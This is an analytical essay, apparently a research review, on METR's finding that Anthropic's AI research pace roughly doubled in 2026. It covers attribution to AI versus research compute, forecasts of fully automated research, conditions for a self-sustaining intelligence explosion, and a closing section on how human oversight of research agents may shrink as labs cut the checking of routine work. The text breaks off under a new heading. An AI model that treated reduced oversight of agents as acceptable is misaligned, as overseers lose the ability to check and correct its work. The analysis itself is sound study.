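The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about how to do the analysis. When METR makes different analytical choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR allows for some of this uncertainty in its overall conclusion, where it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

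The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Adding recent ones raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Based on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. A single jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 gives the same total for the year as a lasting speed-up to 19, so telling them apart requires results from later models. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out a single jump, but outsiders can't test them.

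When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would favor the lower estimate, since a starting point that is too low exaggerates later progress.

Recent progress could also look fast because the baseline was slow, which METR lists among the ways it could be wrong. But progress was even slower in the years before METR's baseline. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its public index sped up by 90% in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and labs put more effort into reinforcement learning. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls in the faster period.

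The biggest limitation is that the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers. Agents in 2026 were much better at these tasks than at judging results or choosing what to study. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on benchmarks but no faster than before at research judgement, and the figure would still be 1.9. METR itself considers the link to broader capabilities uncertain.

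Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so fewer hard questions are left to distinguish one model from the next. Kinniment and colleagues describe a similar problem in METR's tests of public models, where the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why METR credits AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It bases the estimate partly on its confidence that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, didn't cause the acceleration.

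The 80% applies to the pace in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration when it began in late 2025. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a mix of causes may have started the acceleration, but AI is probably the main reason it continues. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted parts. The timing fits the growth in code at Anthropic, most of which came in 2026. AI is a much more plausible cause of a doubling in 2026 than in late 2025.

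AI has contributed mainly by helping researchers. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR's other findings are also right, a lab can roughly double its pace while people still do or direct the most important work.

Readers can't check most of the argument for the 80%. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is believable, since a rival would learn a lot from knowing how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving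 and what is holding them back. The same information would help outsiders separate AI's contribution from other factors.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence alone. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. So it would be a mistake to treat the redacted evidence as proof.

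There are some reasons to worry about METR's independence. It acknowledges that it could lose access to companies if it criticizes redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. But according to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so confirmation bias is unlikely to explain the result.

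### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary, meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress in capabilities that is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

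In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. That version's central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

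Nobody can measure a lab's pace precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. A reader of the public report could easily have concluded from its wording that Anthropic was comfortably below its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold.

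At the start of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said that it had met it. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

The policy allows this because it requires only an expected doubling. But the announcement is therefore partly a forecast, so it adds little to METR's measurement as evidence that progress has already doubled. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The public data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they fit a pace slightly below double about as well as one slightly above it.

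### Did extra chips do part of the work?

METR's process of elimination accounts for training compute, but labs also use compute for experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that labs have a strong incentive to buy more research compute when their researchers become more productive, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

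The argument uses Greenblatt's rule, in which labor L and research compute K give a pace of L^0.55 × K^0.45. One more unit of compute then adds

0.45 × (L/K)^0.55

to the pace. If AI doubles L while K stays the same, an extra chip adds 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much research as it did before. If chips still cost the same, the lab should buy more of them until it has doubled K too, because L/K is then back at its old value and so is the benefit of another chip. The lab ends up with twice as much of both inputs and twice the pace.

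It is less obvious how to divide the credit. Doubling labor first takes the pace from 1 to 1.46, and doubling compute then takes it to 2, so labor gets 46% of the increase. If compute comes first, the pace goes from 1 to 1.37 and then to 2, and labor gets 63%. Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition:

ln 2 = 0.55 × ln 2 + 0.45 × ln 2

Labor therefore gets 55% of the gain and compute gets 45%, whichever comes first.

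Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the speedup that METR credits to AI. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) reports the result as 44% for AI and 36% for research compute, with 20% unexplained. If a lab's pace doubled, AI would account for a factor of 1.36, research compute for 1.28 and the unexplained part for 1.15.

Some of METR's interviews support this account. One researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, which takes more experiments. Another said they were limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in research compute over the next twelve months, which Tadepalli takes to mean that Anthropic can get more compute when needed.

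The weak point, which Tadepalli acknowledges, is the assumption that each extra unit of research compute costs the same. To get more, a lab has to buy scarce chips or take them from training and from customers, and the more it takes, the more valuable the work it gives up. The table shows the same model's results if the cost of an extra unit rises by a fixed percentage each time research compute doubles.

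| Rise in cost per doubling | Research compute when AI doubles labor | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00× | 55% | 44% |
| 15% | 1.66× | 63% | 50% |
| 50% | 1.40× | 72% | 57% |
| 150% | 1.23× | 81% | 64% |
| Lab adds no compute | 1.00× | 100% | 80% |

A cost increase of only about 15% per doubling would bring AI's share back up to half, so the claim that AI accounts for less than half is fragile. There is much more robust support for crediting research compute with a substantial part of the joint gain, since its share is still about a fifth even if its cost rises 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli also finds that if labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even with a fourfold rise.

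The exponents are uncertain too. If the cost of compute is constant, Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the labor exponent implies that AI's share of the whole acceleration is between 24% and 56%. Tadepalli argues against a much higher exponent because labs spend less on staff than on research compute. That is reasonable for a lab staffed by people, but this model also counts agents as labor, and they run on chips, so staff costs understate what a lab now spends on labor.

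A more basic problem is that no public data show how much research compute Anthropic used. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) covers the company's total, which includes serving customers. Even if research compute had grown fourfold every year, that steady growth would have contributed to the earlier pace of research too, and only growth above the old trend can explain an acceleration. Tadepalli shows what a sensible lab would do. It would be surprising if Anthropic had done none of it, but whether it did all of it is a guess. At OpenAI, experiments per researcher had almost levelled off by November while use of agents rose sharply, as one would expect if the lab couldn't add compute quickly enough.

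Anthropic may also have bought chips simply because it could afford them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and notes that more revenue means more money for compute. A company growing that fast would probably have expanded its research compute even if its researchers had not become more productive.

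### Should compute bought because of AI count?

Suppose agents double a lab's research labor, the lab doubles its research compute in response, and research then runs at twice its original pace. If the lab lost the agents but kept the extra chips, research would slow to 1.37 times the original pace. If it also got rid of the extra chips because it no longer needed them, research would return to the original pace. AI has therefore made research either 1.46 times or twice as fast, depending on whether the comparison keeps the extra chips.

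The second comparison is better for predicting what labs will do if nobody intervenes. The lab wouldn't have bought those chips without the agents, so the chips are part of AI's effect. By this comparison, METR's 80% could be right even if Tadepalli is right about the chips.

The first comparison is better for predicting the effect of a limit on research compute. Under such a limit, agents that double research labor would raise the pace by 46% instead of 100%. Tadepalli concludes that this favors regulations that restrict research compute. That conclusion holds only if labor can't replace compute too easily, and estimates based on labs' past spending are inconclusive on this point.

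The wording of Anthropic's threshold doesn't make clear which comparison applies. The second condition contrasts AI with an acceleration in compute, but doesn't mention compute that a lab buys because of AI. In a July note for METR, Kwa took the stricter view that increases in compute don't count towards Anthropic's figure. If AI had to double the pace without help from compute, even METR's 80% would fall short, because it corresponds to a factor of 1.74 for a lab going twice as fast. Cotra's summary sets a looser requirement, that the overall pace has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause.

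The choice also affects how productive researchers must have become. Cotra reasons that if the pace of overall progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. A slightly wider range of 2 to 3 times implies that researchers became 4 to 9 times as productive (the square of the speedup), assuming that labor and research compute matter equally and that AI speeds up only labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 times, because a lab that finds the easy improvements faster also runs out of them faster. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times.

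These numbers are far above Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 in July, so better models would have to account for a very large increase within a few months. But the numbers assume no extra research compute. With an exponent of 0.55 on labor, making research 2.5 times as fast requires an uplift of 5.3 if research compute stays on its old trend, but only 2.5 if the lab expands its compute in proportion. Cotra's point about easy improvements would raise both figures. An uplift of around 10 therefore isn't needed to explain METR's result, and the staff reports are only weak evidence for it because people have judged their own speed badly in the past.

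### Why other labs' indices look different

Other indices show less sign of a change. Epoch AI described the best score on its public index as rising linearly, by 14 points a year, after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Google DeepMind reports roughly linear growth on its own capability index. OpenAI now tracks its own version too and lists it as a research output, alongside lines of code and experiments.

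Under this approach, a straight line on these indices means that the rate of progress hasn't changed. If a lab had begun to speed itself up, its line would bend upward. The steady rate is still fast. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

Catching up could explain part of the gap between Anthropic and the wider frontier. Suppose the best score in the world rises by 14 points a year, and one lab starts 10 points behind after years of improving at the same rate. If it draws level within a year, it gains 24 points, or 1.7 times its usual amount, while the world's best score keeps rising at the same rate as before. The lab's acceleration would be real, but it wouldn't last once the lab had caught up. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it adds other developers, which suggests that part of the result is specific to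 Anthropic.

The indices also cover different models. METR included unreleased ones, which a public index can't do, so a lab that uses its best models internally for months will appear to progress more slowly in a public index. Each lab chooses its own benchmarks, and one lab's models may have nearly mastered a test on which another's can still improve a lot. Anthropic may also get more research out of its agents than the other labs do.

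AI could have contributed even if progress follows a straight line. If improvements get harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort to keep its pace. Agents might be supplying some of that effort, in which case the line would have flattened without them.

### Kaplan on algorithms and compute

In December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of the company's capability gains in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations of training compute, and public estimates of that compute have typically been too high.

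This supports METR's view that bigger training runs didn't cause the acceleration. But the claim covers only most of the models, and a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that Mythos and Fable may have had bigger training runs. The public data show the clearest jump at Mythos, so these exceptions could matter more than their number suggests.

Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because labs find better algorithms by running experiments. An improvement that counts as algorithmic progress in the final model may have taken an enormous amount of research compute to discover. Kaplan's account is therefore evidence against training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it fits Tadepalli's argument about research compute.

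Kaplan also published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve, after OpenAI had released its own. Loss measures how well a model predicts text at the end of its main training run, before reinforcement learning. Models can't saturate it the way they saturate benchmarks, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches them to write code and solve science problems. Progress in reinforcement learning could therefore speed up a lot without bending a lab's loss curve.

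The division between algorithms and compute is somewhat blurred, because some algorithms, such as the transformer, help more in larger training runs. A lab that already has such an algorithm gets more benefit from it by moving to a larger run, even though nobody has discovered anything new. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks this matters little for labs' own figures, because labs probably remeasure their algorithms every few months, and the size of their training runs changes much less in that time.

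Outside estimates are less reliable. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions behind them could change some estimates nearly tenfold, and that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

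## When would labs automate research fully, and would progress then feed on itself?

Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, but people at the company still do or direct the most important parts of training them. If agents took over those parts too, the lab's pace would no longer depend on how many people it employed. Better agents might then keep making research faster, or the lab might get a single boost that fades as good ideas become harder to find.

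### Why the last tasks matter most

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides research into tasks that complement each other, some of which only people can do. In the simplest case, every project needs all the tasks in fixed proportions.

Suppose a lab's 1,000 researchers spend 90% of their time on tasks that agents then learn to do instantly and for free. The researchers all move to the remaining 10% of the work. Ten times as many people now do it, so the lab finishes ten times as many projects. Faster agents can't raise that number further, because people still have to do the remaining tasks in every project.

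If agents do a share s of the work, the pace of research can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1−s). This limit disappears only when agents can do all of the work. Automating the first half of the work doubles the limit, and so does going from 90% to 95%, although that step automates only a tenth as much work.

Fixed proportions are probably too strict. A lab without enough people to choose experiments carefully could have agents run more of them. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the limit becomes

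Maximum pace = [1/(1−s)]^(1/(1−σ))

| Share of work agents can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 4× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | 100× | 370× |
| 99% | 100× | 10,000× | 130,000× |

The value 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of AI automation, not from data on research tasks. The largest numbers in the table also assume unlimited agents. A lab with 1,000 researchers and agents that do the work of 9,000 more can do research at most ten times as fast, whatever σ is. These limits also leave out the chips that experiments need, which could hold the lab back much sooner.

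### Which tasks go first

The break-even rule for delegating tasks determines the order in which a lab automates them. For example, a lab that values a researcher's time at $300 an hour might have two three-hour tasks. The first is watching a training run, where agents succeed 79% of the time and checking takes 15 minutes. The second is choosing which result to follow up. Suppose agents succeed at this 46% of the time, and checking takes 72 minutes because the researcher has to rethink much of the problem.

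The agent is then worth $636 on the first task and $54 on the second. If it costs $160 to run, the lab automates only the first. The lab would still automate the first task if a chip shortage tripled that cost. The second becomes worth automating only if the agent gets better at it or costs two-thirds less to run.

A shortage of chips can also keep people on work that agents can do. Suppose agents can do 90% of the tasks, but a lab with 1,000 researchers has only enough chips for agents to do the work of another 1,000. The tasks that agents can't do then need only 200 people, and the other 800 work alongside agents on the rest. The lab goes twice as fast as it would without agents, instead of the ten times as fast it could go with enough chips.

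Chan and colleagues expect labs to have far more agents than that once AI reaches expert level, if such agents cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that an agent needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough for 20 million agents, though they say the estimate could be off by about a factor of ten in either direction.

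The token figure comes from a benchmark and looks much too low for agents in real use. OpenAI's October figures imply a cost of roughly $420 per agent-workday. At that rate, 20 million agents would cost over $8 billion a day, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter. But even $100 million a day would pay for about 240,000 agent-workdays, many times the number of people any lab employs. A shortage of chips therefore seems more likely to delay full automation than to prevent it.

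To estimate how quickly the human-only share shrinks, *Efficiency vs Capability* assumes a task's difficulty is the time a person needs for it. METR's time horizon, the task length at which models succeed half the time, has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Given the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. At that rate, the human-only share would fall from 50% to 5% in about eleven months. With the paper's lowest value for the spread, the same fall would take more than two years.

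The method probably overstates how fast automation will come. METR uses tasks it can test, so they are a poor guide to how much of a lab's work consists of long or ill-defined projects. Task length also doesn't capture agents' weakness in judgement.

### Dates for full automation

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an automated researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described it as a fully autonomous system that could run independent research projects. According to Fortune, it would set its own research questions. But in September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works "under human supervision", so the company could meet its target while people still approved every project.

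In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) forecast a more demanding milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". A lab reaches it when it would rather rely entirely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters think this will probably happen in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

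| Basis of the forecast | What arrives | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | Automated researcher | By March 2028 |
| Chan and colleagues, from METR's time horizons | Agents that complete months-long research projects | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, from the trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | Superhuman AI researcher | July or September 2027 |
| The same, from Anthropic's data on how far AI automates each task | Superhuman AI researcher | Late 2027 |
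| The same, from the uplift staff report | Superhuman AI researcher | Mid-2028 |
| The same, from their main model, adjusted to fit METR's findings | Superhuman AI researcher | February 2027 |

The agreement among the last four dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. The February date is the least convincing. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs of their model in which AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that speedup below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. Data that fit so few runs could mean that progress is extraordinary or that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues haven't been able to tell what went wrong with the model.

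Other forecasters also brought their dates forward in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, expects very rapid progress very soon, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Anthropic had been vaguer in June, writing that an AI able to design its own successor was not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

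### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the machines' ability to find them. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps progress speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs.

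In Charles Jones's model of idea production, the efficiency A of a lab's software grows at the rate

Ȧ/A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, λ sets how much it speeds up growth, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose agents do all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many agents, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A gives

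Ȧ/A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, growth gets faster as A rises. Economists write this as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is exactly 1, growth stays steady, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

This version assumes that research needs no experiments. Suppose instead that research effort follows Greenblatt's rule, with an exponent of 0.55 on labor, and that research compute is fixed. Better software then raises only the labor part:

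Ȧ/A ∝ A^(0.55λ−β)

Growth now accelerates only if 0.55λ is greater than β, so r must exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. This threshold falls from 3.3 to 1.4 as the labor exponent rises from 0.3 to 0.7, Greenblatt's plausible range. It also falls if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency doubled the number of experiments a chip could run, the threshold would return to 1.

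Whether a model includes compute greatly changes its forecast. Chan and colleagues leave compute out and use average estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.4. If efficiency takes 4.5 months to double at first, each further doubling takes 76% as long as the last. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, efficiency is doubling more than ten times as fast as at the start. With the same numbers but a labor exponent of 0.55 and fixed research compute, each doubling takes 18% longer than the last, and nine doublings take about seven years.

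The speed of an explosion also depends on the individual values of λ and β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is odd because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Halving both parameters would leave r unchanged, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

Full automation would probably bring a big jump in research effort whatever r is. The value of r determines whether the lab keeps accelerating after the jump or gradually slows down.

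### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research input has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability* collects estimates by Ho and Whitfill, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and adds its own.

| Field | Source | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
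| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models | *Efficiency vs Capability* | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only one is above 1.8, and only just. Nearly all of the ranges include 1.

According to Chan and colleagues, estimates of r rely only on proxies for research labor and leave out compute. Ho and Whitfill count the people publishing papers in a field, and *Efficiency vs Capability* uses growth in AI labs' staff. Cunningham and colleagues would include human labor, experiments and agents, weighting the growth of each by its share of spending, but there are no public data on what labs spend on agents.

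Counting only labor makes r look too high if compute grew faster than staff. Suppose a lab's software became three times as efficient in a year in which its staff grew 2.4-fold and its research compute 3.3-fold. Then r is about 1.25 when measured against staff alone, and about 1.1 when measured against both staff and compute with the weights in Greenblatt's rule. The first estimate is above the threshold of 1, which would suggest an acceleration. But the second estimate should be compared with the threshold of 1.8 because it treats compute as an input, and it is far below that threshold.

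Chan and colleagues acknowledge this bias but also give reasons r could be higher than the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out post-training progress, and a smarter AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability*, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress in software. Greater capability lets agents do more of the research tasks, while greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on the tasks they can already do. Separating them avoids counting many weak researchers as equal to one brilliant one, which happens when software quality is measured by a single number.

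The paper proves that an explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, agents finish their own tasks faster but still have to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of agent labor has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress therefore has its own r, and the lower of the two determines whether research accelerates.

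For efficiency, r is about 1.07, because efficiency on fixed tasks has grown about 2.5-fold a year while staff has grown about 2.4-fold. For capability, r is about 3.45, because each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the limit those tasks put on research 11-fold, and a twofold rise would be enough for progress to feed on itself.

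In 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, both values exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. The paper warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that the value for efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of cases, so the main uncertainty is how fast AI is getting cheaper to run. The paper's main source for this, the falling price of using open models, gives an r for efficiency of about 1.4. Another source, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, gives about 0.1.

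But the model leaves out experiments. If labor had an exponent of 0.55 and research compute were fixed, the r for efficiency would have to exceed 1.8, and it does so in only about one in nine simulations. The 49% is therefore closer to an upper estimate than a central one, unless better software also greatly reduces the compute that experiments need. On the other hand, the model treats superhuman skill at choosing research directions only as an efficiency gain, so it may underestimate the effect of very capable agents.

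Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, even with people still involved in the research, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on the uplift that engineers report, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. If the index rises by 14 points a year, research becomes 3.3 times as productive in a year at 9% per point, and seven times as productive at 15%. The 9% estimate is rough and relies on self-reports, but it appears to be rising.

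### Four kinds of friction

The September review by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It considers four things that could stop an explosion: diminishing returns, shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time. It concludes that an explosion is possible, though the evidence is preliminary.

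Their evidence is strongest on diminishing returns, where they rely on the estimates of r. They consider the evidence on compute mixed. They expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. Labs can partly get around this in fields where a model can try many solutions and check which ones work. AI research is fairly well suited to this because agents can test a change and measure the result, while biology often needs slower real-world experiments.

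They have mainly a theoretical result on hard-to-automate tasks, which is that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome the bottleneck these tasks create. They have no direct evidence on slow steps. The most important of these is training, since a large run can take three months or more.

Slow training runs could be a major constraint. Chan and colleagues calculate that the ninth doubling of efficiency would take only about two weeks. To keep that pace, a lab that needs three months to train each generation of models would have to fit several doublings into one generation, or keep improving the same model with post-training. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that progress can't approach infinite speed at a finite date unless the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once shrinks rapidly towards zero.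 Even without that, progress can grow faster than exponentially, which might be just as hard for a society to keep up with.

### Extrapolating from Anthropic

Cotra's case for an imminent explosion doesn't depend on any estimate of r. It starts from the doubled pace at Anthropic, from which Cotra infers that AI makes researchers there about ten times as productive.

Because the lab now uses up easy improvements faster, AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. If Anthropic has kept up a doubled pace for a year, mostly because of AI, the feedback loop has already been overcoming diminishing returns, even with people still doing some of the work. More capable models should increase AI's contribution again and bring the next models sooner. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the next twelve months. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence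 within a year.

A simple calculation shows why the dates come so close. Suppose the pace of research doubles each time a lab makes as much progress as it used to make in two years. A lab already working at twice its old pace would reach four times that pace in about nine months and eight times about four months later. Suppose instead that each doubling takes twice as much progress as the last. The lab would then need about 17 months for every doubling, so research would keep getting faster but without a sudden explosion. A single observed doubling fits both patterns, so the extrapolation depends on an assumption that nobody can yet test.

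Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts much of the evidence but draws a weaker conclusion. In the loop Davidson describes, more capable models supply more research labor, more labor adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The first stage now looks much stronger to Davidson, but the second looks only slightly stronger. A doubled pace rules out the view that extra labor barely helps, but not the view that compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Davidson now expects full automation sooner but thinks an explosion "could still go either way".

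### The case for a plateau

Tadepalli doubts that AI contributes as much as Cotra thinks. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) considers a sevenfold uplift, which is below Cotra's figure. With that uplift, Greenblatt's model implies that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its research compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that people at Anthropic would reject both trades.

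OpenAI's survey offered its staff similar trades. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team, or alternatively 30% of its compute, for frontier agents. Tadepalli converts these answers to an uplift of about 1.3. But the survey compared frontier agents with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made people 1.5 times as productive, the total uplift would be about 2. That is still far below seven, which weakens Cotra's estimate, but it doesn't refute the estimate because it comes from a different lab.

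Tadepalli also points to Google DeepMind, which caught up with its rivals' public models in the autumn even though its internal models had probably been weaker. If a lab's own AI were now the main source of its progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. This is some evidence that it isn't, but a lab that is behind can also catch up by copying ideas that the leaders had to discover.

A real acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of compute, and agents are good at improving only the second. If they cut that step's compute use a hundredfold, the total falls from 100 to 50.5. Researchers would see rapid progress for a while, but overall efficiency could not double until someone improved the first step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt and consider it likely, because agents will probably help most with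 the parts of training where success is easy to measure.

Agents might also become superhuman at improving algorithms without improving as fast at anything else. A lab could then automate its research and still have to wait for the data it needs to train models for medicine or management. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR measured only progress towards automating AI research, which isn't evidence that the next step will be easy.

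In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues reviewed the possible bottlenecks. They did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration. That seems right for each bottleneck alone. But such an acceleration would have to get past all of them, so it is less likely than it appears when each bottleneck is considered separately.

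If progress plateaus with a fixed supply of chips, the plateau might not last, because more capable models earn a lab more money, which buys more chips for agents, experiments and training. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the feedback from software, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An acceleration that depends on new chips would be slower, since they require factories and data centers that take years to build.

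## How much human oversight would survive?

A lab whose agents could do all of its research might still employ people to oversee them. Oversight consists of choosing which questions to study and which results to follow up, checking the agents' work, and authorizing major steps, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model.

Adding agents increases some kinds of oversight more than others. The amount of work to check rises with the number of agents. The number of decisions about direction rises more slowly if each project uses more agents. The number of major steps may hardly rise, because a lab with a hundred times as many agents won't train a hundred times as many frontier models.

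Authorizing a major step therefore costs little in wages, even in a highly automated lab. If 20 people spend six weeks reviewing a new model at $300 an hour, their time costs about $1.4 million, a tiny amount for a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing. The main drawback is that the lab can't use the model during those six weeks. Checking everyday work takes far more hours in total, so labs will probably cut it first.

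### Why judgement becomes more valuable

Suppose research output is a CES function of agent work and human judgement, with equal weights, and a lab increases its agent work tenfold while human judgement stays the same.

| σ between agent work and judgement | Value of an extra hour of judgement | Judgement's share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3× | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2× | 50% |
| 2 | 2.1× | 24% |
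| Perfect substitutes | 1× | 9% |

The last column assumes that the lab pays for each input according to what an extra unit adds. Unless agents can perfectly replace human judgement, an hour of that judgement becomes more valuable, and the lab has a good reason to keep the people who supply it.

A lab has less reason to have researchers check routine work, because reading an agent's code takes time from choosing experiments, and that time is now worth two or three times as much. The higher value of researchers' time protects their jobs but also makes their reviews more expensive.

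Waiting for a review also adds expense, because a project's agents either stop or move to less useful work in the meantime. At October's rough list price of $53 per agent-hour, a one-hour wait idles about $160 worth of agent time on a project with three agents and $5,300 on one with a hundred. The true cost is lower if the agents have other useful work, and higher if a rival is close behind.

### How many minutes per agent?

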